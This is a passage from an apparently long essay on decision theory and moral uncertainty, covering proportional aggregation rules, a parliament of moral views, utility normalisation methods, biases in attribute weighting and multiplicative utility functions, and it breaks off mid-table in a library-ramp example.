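If 99 members like only A and one likes only B, the utilitarian rule gives B nothing, the egalitarian rule gives it half, and the other two rules give it 1%. Aziz and colleagues think the egalitarian rule may suit a club that offers essential training to all its members, but not a city budget, where the number of supporters should matter.

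Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, argues that the 1/*n* guarantee permits unfair rules. He would guarantee every subgroup, such as a social class or an ethnic group, a fair probability that at least one of its members likes the outcome. This guarantee is compatible with efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of members and outcomes only if there are at most four members or at most three outcomes.

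### Paying for public projects

Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation. More than 10 million did so in 2017, directing over €300 million. Each names only one organisation, although many would presumably be happy to support several. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) studies how to divide the money if people could list all the organisations they approve of. Maximising total utility would usually give everything to the most popular organisation, and people who didn't approve of it would have no reason to take part.

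They propose maximizing the Nash product, with each person's utility raised to the power of her contribution. In one example, two people contribute €1 each. The first values only project *a*, at 1 per euro. The second values *a* at 1 per euro and *b* at 3. Total utility is highest if *b* gets both euros, which leaves the first person with no utility. Maximizing the Nash product gives €1.50 to *a* and €0.50 to *b*.

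A simple procedure, starting with €1 for each project, leads to the same division. The second person gets a quarter of her utility from *a* and three quarters from *b*, so she divides her euro in that ratio. The first person still gives a whole euro to *a*, which now has €1.25. When the second person recalculates her split, the total for *a* rises to about €1.36, and with further repetitions it approaches €1.50. Brandl and colleagues prove that, in general, the procedure approximates the highest Nash product.

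The rule provably gives each contributor two guarantees. The final division can be reached without spending her money on any project that is worthless to her. And if she contributes another euro, her utility from the fund rises by at least as much as if that euro went to the project she values least among those with some value to her. The rule also protects groups. If all contributors pay equal amounts and 1% of them value only a certain set of projects, those projects get at least 1% of the money.

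Brandl and colleagues cite a 2002 result that the logarithm is the only function of people's utilities that can be used in the weighted sum to guarantee every like-minded group its share. If 99% of people like only A and 1% like only B, adding square roots instead of logarithms gives B 0.01%, which is too little. Adding the negative of 1/*u* gives B about 9%, which leaves A with less than its 99%.

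These guarantees do not ensure that contributors get as much as they would by spending on their favourite project, and Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can ensure this. In the example with two contributors, the second person gets a utility of 3 from the Nash division, but she would get 4 if she stayed out and gave her euro directly to *b* while the first person's euro went to *a*. She could also get 4 by claiming that *a* is worthless to her. Brandl and colleagues set such lies aside, because every efficient rule other than a dictatorship is vulnerable to them.

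### A parliament of moral views

Proportional rules are more attractive for moral uncertainty because components inside one mind don't have to be given the chance to lie. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a form of internal bargaining in which each theory starts with a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. Newberry and Ord instead imagine a parliament in which each theory has one delegate for each percentage point of credence. The delegates bargain, then each votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting*. It resembles random dictatorship, except that delegates can first agree to vote for a compromise.

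In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, and the 10 who speak for all animals also strongly oppose the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the lentil curry. Without a deal, the 40 delegates for human welfare would give the pie a 40% chance, so the other delegates have good reason to offer them something. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry.

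The main alternative to the parliament is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which scores each option by adding up its choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by credence in that theory. Newberry and Ord object that this requires comparisons between theories that may have no common scale, and that it can be fanatical. For example, a person's tiny credence in a view on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human could determine most of her decisions. In the parliament, that view would have a small fraction of a delegate, and raising its stakes would not increase that fraction.

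A lottery could still pick an option that is appalling on almost every view. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This protects a view with a small weight only if the other delegates prefer a compromise to the lottery. If A and B conflict and no compromise exists, B always loses, although its delegate believed that it had a 1% chance.

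The parliament can also be inconsistent. If three theories with equal credence rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Considering each decision separately can produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series.

Suppose A and B disagree about two decisions. Winning the first is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, and winning the second is worth 1 to A and 10 to B. If the agent applies the Nash product to each decision separately, with each side's utility from losing as its fallback, B has a 1% chance of winning each. The expected totals are 10.89 for A and 0.11 for B. If the agent considers both decisions together, A always wins the first and B has an 11% chance of winning the second. A's expected total is still 10.89, but B's rises to 1.1.

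Newberry and Ord acknowledge that combining all of a person's decisions would solve the problem but make the parliament useless in practice. They recommend convening it for well-defined decisions with significant moral stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version leaves the question open, because a weighted sum that takes each theory's scale from the structure of its own utilities shares many of bargaining's advantages.

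### Trade between value systems

The gain from combining decisions comes from trade, in which each side gives up what it values less. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, so each would get nearly everything it wanted. If the minority controlled 1% of the resources before the trade, it would end up with almost a hundred times as much.

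Such trades are possible when groups value different places or materials, or differ in their patience or attitude to risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they can create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

Trade helps much less when both views value resources linearly. Forethought compares Annie and Bob, who each want to promote the worship of a different god, with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have similar values but little to offer each other, because nobody can serve both gods at once. Either of them could probably strike a better deal with Claudia. When no hybrid serves both views and both want the same resources, a view that starts with 1% of the resources ends with about 1%.

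The timing of a deal also matters. Some people want a comfortable life first and would put any further wealth towards a goal with no upper limit. A modest payment gives them most of what they want while they are poor, but satisfying them costs far more once they are rich. The outcome also depends on who has power at the time. A majority that can pass laws may ban something it slightly dislikes, even if a minority treasures it.

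Committees can get some of the benefits of trade without negotiating. With *storable votes*, each member has a stock of votes to spread over a series of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose three members always oppose the other two. Under ordinary majority rule, the two always lose. If everyone instead has two votes to spread over two decisions, the two can put all four of their votes on the decision they care about most. They win it 4 to 3 as long as each majority member casts one vote on each decision.

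Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008) modeled this system and tested it in laboratory experiments in *Minorities and Storable Votes*. In the model, the minority wins occasionally, mostly when it feels strongly about a decision and the majority doesn't, so total welfare falls only a little and can even rise. In the experiments, how often the minority won, each group's payoffs and the total payoffs were all close to the predictions. A lone voter among a hundred could save one vote per decision and win about one decision in a hundred, but only if the others never saved votes to stop her.

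### Choosing the fallback

The fallback can affect the Nash product as much as the weights do. For people, the fallback may be a matter of fact, such as each colleague keeping her £10. For moral views, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. Their candidates include doing nothing, the result of random dictatorship, and each theory's worst outcome, either among all options or only among those on the Pareto frontier.

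In the example of the grant-maker with four applications, the painful research on rats can change his choice even though he would never fund it. Suppose he has equal credence in his two views, can split the money, and maximises the Nash product. If each view's fallback is its worst value on the Pareto frontier, the money goes to the disease programme. If the fallback is the worst value among all the options, the rat research lowers the all-species view's fallback from 10 to −50. Any agreement then counts as a large gain on that view, so the product puts more emphasis on the other view, and the money goes to cash transfers.

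Using only the frontier avoids this but can be terrible for a cheap component. Consider again the B that needs one billionth of the budget. The worst efficient outcome for A is the one that fully funds B, and it leaves A with nearly everything. With this fallback, A has almost nothing to gain from agreement, so the rule treats B's tiny cost as if it were the whole budget:

| Rule | B's needs met at weight 10⁻¹² | B's needs met at weight 0.01 |
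|---|---|---|
| Nash product, A gets nothing at the fallback | 0.1% | 100% |
| Nash product, fallback from the Pareto frontier | 0.0000000001% | 1% |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 100% |

At a weight of 0.01, B does a hundred times better under the weighted sum than under this version of the product, so a proportional rule doesn't always favour small components. Someone who adopts a proportional rule to protect small components has to justify the choice of fallback as well as the formula.

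### Threats

When the parties are separate agents, each may try to change the fallback. In the linear example, B gets 1% when the fallback is zero for both sides. If A can credibly threaten to push B's utility down to −0.0101 unless they agree, the product is highest when B gets nothing. B can threaten A too, but threatening to push A's utility down to −1 would only raise B's share from 1% to 2%.

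Forethought describes a man who cares about animals and is told to hand over resources or see many of them mistreated. Whether or not he gives in, the world is worse in his view than if the person threatening him had never been there. Scrupulous people may be less willing to make such threats and so lose more to those who do. If anyone carries out a threat, the damage can be far greater, particularly on views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Forethought concludes that preventing threats would be worth a considerable sacrifice, but doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

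A single agent with several goals can choose a fallback that can't be manipulated in favor of any goal, but when separate agents bargain, the protection depends on institutions that the formula assumes exist.

### Lotteries and consistency

Proportional rules also conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two components have equal weights and a fallback of zero. One way to extend the Nash product to lotteries is to multiply the components' expected utilities. A coin toss then scores 0.5, while either option alone scores 0. This ranking agrees with Diamond's view that a fair chance can be better than picking a winner, but it violates the independence axiom.

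The alternative is to calculate the product for each outcome and then average the results. This version follows expected utility theory. But like scoring outcomes by whoever is worse off, it violates the Pareto condition, because the coin toss now scores 0 and ranks below a guaranteed 0.4 for each component. Harsanyi's theorem implies that no extension of the product can satisfy both expected utility theory and the Pareto condition.

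A defender who multiplies expected utilities also has to explain why the agent should accept the lottery's result. Suppose B has a weight of 0.01 and wins the draw. The outcome (0, 1) scores 0 and another draw scores about 0.95, so an agent that reapplies the rule will want to redraw. It would also want to redraw if A had won. B's 1% chance therefore matters only if the agent can commit to the first result.

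## How the choice of scale changes a weight

The examples so far gave A a weight of 0.99 and B a weight of 0.01, mostly on scales running from 0 to 1. Suppose we multiply B's utility by 1,000 and leave both weights alone. B's preferences stay the same, because the unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is arbitrary. But in terms of the old utilities, the agent now maximises 0.99u_A + 10u_B. If we divide by 10.99 so that the coefficients add up to 1, B's coefficient is about 0.91, so B now outweighs A.

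The weighted Nash product gives the same choice whatever the units, but a rule that adds utilities needs a scale. Some people conclude that "a weight of 1%" has no meaning until someone has fixed the scales. Others think that a person who calls one aim a hundred times as important as another means something definite, which should stay the same across decisions.

### Coefficients, exchange rates and shares

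People use the word "weight" for the coefficient in the sum, for the rate at which the agent would exchange A for B, and for the share of resources that B receives. Any of these can be small while another is large. For example, a transport agency might be able to save an hour of travel for every £20 it spends, however much it spends. Suppose it is willing to give up 10,000 hours of saved travel to prevent one death, and 3 minutes to plant one tree. Preventing a death costs £1 million and planting a tree costs 50p. The table pairs each of these aims with travel time, using coefficients that add up to 1.

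| Second objective | Unit for travel time | Its coefficient | Travel time given up for one unit of it | Its share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | Millions of hours | 1% | 10,000 hours | 0 |
| Deaths prevented | Thousands of hours | 91% | 10,000 hours | 0 |
| Trees planted | Hours | 5% | 3 minutes | 100% |

The first two rows describe the same agency making the same choices. It spends nothing on preventing deaths because the £1 million needed to prevent one would save 50,000 hours, and it would give up only 10,000 hours for a life. It spends everything on trees because £20 would either save one hour or buy 40 trees, and it would give up two hours for 40 trees.

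The exchange rate is the best guide to what the agency wants. It stays the same when a utility is rescaled, and we can check it by asking whether the agency would accept a particular trade. But it doesn't determine the share of the budget that an objective gets, which also depends on costs. If the agency could prevent one death by rebuilding a dangerous crossing for £100,000, it would do so, and this would take only 0.2% of a £50 million budget. Inferring that an objective gets a small share because the agency cares about it only slightly therefore requires further premises about costs.

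### Giving every component the same range

*Range normalisation* sets each component's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Kenneth Arrow credited the idea in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from conversation. Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and range normalisation is one way to fix them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that adding up people's range-normalised utilities is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for social choice. One of Arrow's axioms makes the group's ranking of two options independent of all other options. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part that stops the ranking from responding to the strength of people's preferences. The reason they quote is that we can't say one person's preference between two options is stronger than another person's without comparing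 those options with others.

Those further options can then change the result. In the council's choice of road, the direct route had a value of 1.00 for travel time and 0 for the wood, while the slight detour had 0.995 and 0.9. With weights of 0.99 for travel time and 0.01 for the wood, the detour scored higher. If we normalise over just these two routes, the gap in travel time grows from 0.005 to 1. The direct route then scores 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the council builds through the wood.

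Now suppose an engineer adds a road over the hills, with values of (0, 0.9). The council won't build it, because the detour is far quicker and just as good for the wood. But adding it increases the range of travel time from 0.005 to 1, which reduces the coefficient on travel time, measured on the original scale, from 198 to 0.99. The detour now scores 0.995 and the direct route 0.990, so the wood survives because the list includes the hill road.

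Adding an option can also shrink a component's influence. Suppose the grant-maker has equal credence in his two views. When the list contains cash transfers, leaflets and the disease programme, range normalisation gives the disease programme 0.70 and the other two 0.50 each. Adding the research on rats stretches the range of the all-species view from 10 points to 70. The disease programme's 5-point lead over cash transfers on that view then shrinks from 0.50 to 0.07 after normalisation, and cash transfers win by 0.93 to 0.91. Whoever draws up the list can therefore weaken a view by adding an option that is very bad on that view.

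Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish *narrow* methods, which set the scale afresh for each decision, from *broad* methods, which set it once across all the decisions an agent might face. A narrow method inflates the influence of any theory that has little at stake in the decision. With only two options, it scores each theory's preferred option 1 and the other 0. The choice then becomes a vote weighted by credence, so a theory with a 1% weight always loses to a single rival.

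As in the parliament of moral views, such votes can produce cycles under any narrow method. A broad method avoids this and lets a decision about lying have high stakes for a Kantian and low stakes for a utilitarian. But it is much harder to use, because the agent has to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a criterion for the correct choice rather than a procedure for finding it.

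### Giving every component the same spread

Even when it is broad, range normalisation has a further problem, because it depends only on the highest and lowest values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute prohibition on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. The gap between lying and not lying covers the whole range on the absolutist view, but less than a billionth of it on the utilitarian view, because only a few lives are at stake. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the prohibition were 0.000001%.

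If we normalise over her two options alone, utilitarianism outweighs the other theory by 0.99 to 0.01, and she should lie. Her 1% credence can therefore determine the choice or have almost no effect on it, depending on which options we use to set the scale.

*Variance normalisation* takes all the options into account by dividing each component's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose an agent might face any of 100 options, all equally likely. On view A, one option is worth 1, one is worth 0, 49 are worth 0.499 and 49 are worth 0.501. View B assigns 0 to the half of the options it forbids and 1 to the half it permits. The standard deviation is about 0.071 for A and 0.5 for B. The agent has 99% credence in A and must choose between a forbidden option that A puts at 0.501 and a permitted one that A puts at 0.499.

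| Scale | A's case for the forbidden option | B's case for the permitted option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range | 0.002 | 0.010 | Permitted |
| Broad variance | 0.028 | 0.020 | Forbidden |

Views that sort options into two categories, like B, do well under range normalisation because ordinary decisions often involve the views' whole range. Variance normalisation reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If A's two middle values were only half as far apart, the agent would choose the permitted option on both scales.

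Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that range normalisation is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the distance from the average option to the worst one (in effect Sen's example) or to the best one (Sepielli's). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that both alternatives treat mirror-image theories unequally. Suppose one theory gives 99 options a value of 1 and one option a value of 0, while its mirror image gives 99 options 0 and one option 1. Equalising the distance from the average to the best option gives the first theory 99 times as much influence as the second.

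One way to judge the methods is by a principle of *equal say*, which requires that theories with equal credence have, in some sense, equal influence. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, so we can measure a theory's say by its distance from complete indifference. If a theory gives two options values of −4 and 1, it is five times as far from indifference as one that gives them 3 and 4. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, equal say requires equal variance. If we measure distance only by the largest difference, the same argument supports range normalisation. If we add up the absolute differences, it supports equalising the average distance from the median option.

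In their second argument, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider how much a theory would gain, on its own terms, from a little extra credence. Equalising this gain across theories again leads to equal variance, provided that the agent starts out sufficiently ignorant about the options and theories it will face. If we equalise only each theory's chance of changing the decision, we should instead equalise the average gap between pairs of options. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best measure, and it is the only one that both arguments can support.

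Range and variance normalisation, in their broad forms, give every component the same range or spread, so no component can have modest stakes in general. A faint wish to learn the cello is put on the same scale as a lifelong ambition, and only the coefficient can reflect the difference in importance. This at least gives "a weight of 1%" a clear meaning. Without normalisation, the utilities may already reflect how faint the wish is, and a small coefficient would then count its faintness twice.

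Critics of equal say object that one can't be unfair to a moral theory, and that if a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree with one another about whether equal say shows how theories actually compare. They think it is more clearly relevant if the aim is to prevent a theory with a tiny credence from dominating every choice, or to put theories on a common scale when no true comparison exists.

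### Weighting a specific change

Decision analysts usually fix the scale by asking people to compare specific changes in the attributes. With *swing weights*, a car buyer imagines a car that is as bad on each attribute as the worst available model. She picks the attribute she would most like to improve to the best available value, gives that change 100 points, and scores the other changes relative to it.

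*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how scaling each attribute to the range of the available options can go wrong. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on her list cost between $15,900 and $16,100. Suppose we score each attribute from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, then wins with a total of 7, all of it from price, although it is the worst on everything else. The Accord costs $200 more and is the best on everything else, but it scores only 3.

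If utility is linear and the buyer's weight of 0.7 for price referred to a range of $8,000, the weight should be divided by 40 when the range is only $200. After similar corrections to the other attributes, price has a weight of 0.18, the smallest of the four, and the Accord wins easily. The buyer cares as much about money as before, but this choice barely affects her finances.

A component gets a small swing weight when the difference between the worst and best options on it matters little to the decision. If the weights are fixed instead, rescaling each component to the range of the available options inflates the influence of a component with a narrow range. When the buyer adds a $30,000 car that widens the price range, she can raise the swing weight on price to match and keep her ranking of the original cars.

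### How people state weights

This correction works only if people change their weights when the range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges of attributes and asked subjects to judge how important each attribute was. They tested direct comparison of importance and a method that infers weights by regression. Subjects adjusted their weights too little with both methods, though the regression method did better. Monat reports that the values on their adjustment index, where 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none, ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

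How much people adjust a weight to an attribute's range depends heavily on how they are asked for the weight. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they used swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that weights respond more to ranges when the task makes people compare changes in one attribute with changes in another.

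Even an index of 0.62 may not be enough. In the car example, it would lower the weight on price only from 0.7 to 0.51, and the Cavalier would still score higher than the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94.

Some researchers interpret the same evidence as a sign that people have stable weights. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron in 1991, five of which found no effect of range. The exception used artificial scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that subjects couldn't relate to anything they knew. Beattie and Baron concluded that people have a "true weight" for an attribute that doesn't vary with context. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) found negligible sensitivity to range in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, and suggested that people have an implicit range of plausible alternatives in mind.

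Monat therefore proposes keeping people's importance weights and changing the scale. He asks buyers which prices they would consider excellent and terrible for a car of that type, even if no car on the list costs that much. He tested this on 42 students and staff at an American university, who chose between three cars priced within $200 of each other. With his method, everyone ranked the Saturn above the Cavalier, which cost $100 less but had slightly worse fuel economy and style. With swing weights, six people ranked the Cavalier higher. In a similar experiment with televisions, when using swing weights, 23% of participants departed from the ranking that Monat considered correct, but nobody did when using his method.

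The results show that the two methods can disagree, but not which one is right. Monat assumes that $100 should hardly matter, but someone could reasonably prefer the money to a little more style. The people whose swing weights led to the unexpected ranking gave price a median weight of 0.33, close to their ordinary importance weight of 0.36. This gives Monat some support, because it suggests they may not have adjusted for the narrow range at all.

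### Splitting an objective

The list of attributes can change a weight as well. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave subjects three objectives, split into three, four, five or six attributes in total. The more detailed parts of the list received significantly higher weights. This happened with several methods, although somewhat less when the researchers inferred weights from overall judgements of the options. An advocate could therefore raise the weight of "the environment" by listing air, water and wildlife separately.

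Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by dividing the weight equally among attributes and then adjust too little. Even a slight tendency to do this makes a large difference to a small weight. Suppose a person intends to give B 1% of the weight, but moves only nine tenths of the way there from an equal division. If A and B have one attribute each, B starts at 50% and ends at 5.9%. If B has three attributes and A has one, B starts at 75% and ends at 8.4%.

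Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that group averages, which drift towards equal weights, can't show that individuals have the bias. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports another experiment, in which splitting could raise or lower an attribute's weight, and proposes that people's answers mainly reflect the order of importance. If so, a stated weight of 5% may mean little more than that the attribute ranks last.

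### Whether any scale is neutral

Both sides of the dispute over importance weights agree on the mathematics. Monat grants that a statement like "saving lives is ten times as important as saving money" is meaningful only if we can identify the scales it is based on. He thinks people have such scales in mind, perhaps subconsciously, and that analysts should make them explicit. Defenders of swing weights prefer to ask about the options being considered.

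Results from Monat's method still depend heavily on the endpoints a person names. The worst price his subjects could imagine for an ordinary family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If the best price is $18,000, naming $60,000 instead of $31,000 as the worst reduces the effect of a given price difference by about two thirds, even if the importance weights stay the same.

Statistical methods avoid such questions but require other choices. Variance normalisation needs a measure of distance and, in its broad form, a prior probability for each option the agent might face. In the example with 100 options, the two extremes had a combined probability of 2%. If the agent had assigned them 20%, A's standard deviation would have been about three times as large, and the permitted option would have won. Two people with the same moral views and credences could therefore reach opposite decisions because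 they expected different options.

Stuart Armstrong writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that his search with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord for a principled method "failed" in a certain sense. He notes that every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences, and doesn't just follow one component, can be manipulated by lying and depends on irrelevant alternatives. No such normalisation is therefore neutral in the sense that nobody can influence the scale by changing the list of options or misreporting their preferences.

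One can still defend a scale as suitable for a purpose. For a single agent with several goals, explicit trade-offs seem best because they express the agent's own priorities and don't need to be neutral between goals. Between people, range normalisation gives everyone the same scale, which a society may want even if some people feel more strongly than others. But that is a view about fairness, and it relies on knowing how many people there are. Goals have no natural count, so if an agent gives each goal the same range and an equal weight, dividing "health" into sleep, diet and exercise can triple the influence of health.

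## Objectives that depend on one another

Splitting health into sleep, diet and exercise also assumes that the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. For someone who sleeps four hours a night, an extra hour at the gym may do little good. A weighted sum can't represent this, because a given change in one component adds the same amount to the total whatever happens to the others. If B is worth a lot when A is going well and almost nothing otherwise, a single weight can't describe how much B matters.

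### When preferences add up

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, discuss a new doctor whose job offers differ in salary, location and prestige. Suppose she is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor when both jobs are equally prestigious. Salary and location are *preferentially independent* of prestige if her preference between two equally prestigious jobs never depends on how prestigious they are. If every subset of the attributes is preferentially independent of the others, the attributes are *mutually* preferentially independent.

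When there are three or more attributes and her preferences are continuous, which excludes lexical orderings, they can be written as a sum of one function per attribute if and only if this condition holds. Smith and Dyer cite Debreu's 1960 work and a 1976 book by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa for this result. With two attributes, A and B, preferential independence requires only that the ranking of each attribute's levels doesn't depend on the other attribute. Many kinds of interaction meet this requirement, so the theorem for two attributes needs a further condition on trade-offs.

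Even when preferences can be represented by a sum, an improvement in one attribute may be worth more when another is high. In one of Smith and Dyer's examples, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. Her preferences are mutually preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But an improvement in quality from better health is still worth more to her if she will live longer.

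If an analyst asks her which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally answer 0.6. But on the logarithmic scale that makes her preferences additive, the halfway point is about 0.45. If the analyst uses her answer, puts quality and the square root of years on scales from 0 to 1, and adds them with equal weights, fifty years at a quality of 0.2 will rank above ten years at 0.6, although she prefers the shorter life.

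Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that taking exponentials always turns a sum into a product without changing the ranking of outcomes that are certain. The two forms are no longer equivalent when the numbers must also represent strength of preference or expected utility.

Adding utilities under risk requires a stronger condition. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* states that a person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each objective considered separately. A farmer who needs both rain and seed would violate this condition. One coin toss gives her both on heads and neither on tails. Another gives her only rain on heads and only seed on tails. Each toss offers a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of seed, so an additive utility function ranks them equally, but the farmer prefers the first.

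The proof of Harsanyi's theorem used a similar pair of lotteries. Ann and Bob were each indifferent between them, so the group had to be indifferent too. The farmer has no such reason to be indifferent, because rain and seed have no preferences for her to respect. An agent's goals may be more like rain and seed than like Ann and Bob.

### A weight that depends on the other component

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a condition that allows some interaction. A component is *utility independent* of the others if the agent's preferences among lotteries over it, with the others fixed, are the same wherever they are fixed. If two components are each utility independent of the other, the agent's utility function is either additive or *multiplicative*. For any number of components, the multiplicative form is

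1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ),

where each utility runs from 0 to 1, k₁ to kₙ are scaling constants, and *k* is chosen so that *u* is 1 when every component is at its best. For A and B, this simplifies to

u = k_A u_A + k_B u_B + (1 − k_A − k_B) u_A u_B.

If k_A and k_B add up to 1, the last term disappears and leaves a weighted sum. If their sum is less than 1, A and B are complements, like rain and seed. If it is more than 1, A and B are substitutes, like two backup generators.

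The constant k_B is what B adds when it goes from its worst level to its best *while A is at its worst*. With A at its best, the same improvement adds 1 − k_A, which can be very different:

| k_A | k_B | What B adds when A is at its worst | What B adds when A is at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Someone who asks the agent in the second row about B when A is going badly will wrongly conclude that B hardly matters. They would make the same mistake with the agent in the third row by asking when A is going well. The phrase "a weight of 1%" describes B at every level of A only in the first row.

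According to *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, an interviewer can check whether the conditions hold by asking only about trade-offs between two attributes at a time or lotteries over one. Keeney tried this with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her two objectives were to avoid running short of blood that doctors requested and to avoid letting blood expire unused. He found that utility independence held and arrived at a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

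### A small exponent with a veto

In the extreme case of complements, neither component is worth anything without the other. If the agent raises A and B to the power of their weights and multiplies the results, its utility is A^0.99 × B^0.01. The table compares this with the weighted sum when A is at its maximum of 1.

| B | 0.99A + 0.01B | A^0.99 × B^0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
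| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.955 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.990 | 0.871 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.990 | 0.501 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0 |

Losing 99% of B reduces the total by only about 4.5%, and B has to fall to 10⁻³⁰ before the total halves. But if B is exactly zero, the total is zero. Even a tiny exponent therefore rules out options that eliminate B, but otherwise lets the agent neglect B almost completely. The agent would accept a certain fall in B from 1 to 0.37 to avoid a 1% chance of losing B altogether.

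The veto depends on where B's scale has its zero. If we move B's worst level from 0 to 0.01, the worst outcome lowers the product by 4.5% instead of making it zero. The same shift in a weighted sum wouldn't change any choice. In the weighted Nash product, the fallback point sets the zero. An agent that multiplies its goals has to define what counts as having none of B, which is fairly clear for rain but much less clear for beauty or diversity.

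### The value of the future as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of humanity's future may be a product of several relatively independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones or a diverse world of happy engineered drones could fall far short of the ideal. On this model, a future has to do well on nearly every factor to be at least half as good as the best feasible one.

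They illustrate the point by drawing five factors at random between 0 and 1 and multiplying them. The average future is worth about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.6% of futures are at least half as good as that. If we averaged the factors instead, about 69% of futures would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

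As evidence that value might behave this way, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth is distributed roughly as if many factors had been multiplied together. They also suggest that someone whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. Neither observation is strong evidence that value is a product. The goods in a life needn't combine in the way that people acquire money, and a sum in which severe pain subtracts a great deal would explain the second case equally well.

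The result also depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to get one of them right may well get the others right too. If all five always had the same value, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best feasible one. The result also depends on the range of values each factor can take. If each factor were always at least 0.8, every future would be worth at least about a third of the maximum.

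Factors might also multiply within each region while the values of the regions add up, so a single mistake would ruin the whole future only if every region made it. On the linear views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, large enough regions contribute independently. If a tenth of all galaxies got everything right, the future would then have at least a tenth of the best achievable value, provided the rest were no worse than empty.

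For small components, the exponents matter most. The toy model gives every factor an exponent of 1. A factor with an exponent of 0.01, drawn at random in the same way, would reduce the average value by only about 1%. On this model, a minor consideration can ruin the future only if it can fall extremely close to zero, so anyone who proposes a new factor has to show both that it multiplies the others and that it could plausibly fall that low.

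### When the larger objective picks the design

Components can also depend on each other through the options, even when the agent simply adds their utilities. Suppose a council is renovating a library and cares mostly about saving money, but also slightly about wheelchair access. It scores access as 1 if the building has a ramp at any entrance and 0 otherwise. Three ramps would meet this criterion. What the council's disabled residents wanted was to get in as easily as everyone else, which we can score separately:

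| Design | Cost | Access as stated | Access as wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ramp | £0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back door, past the bins | £2,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
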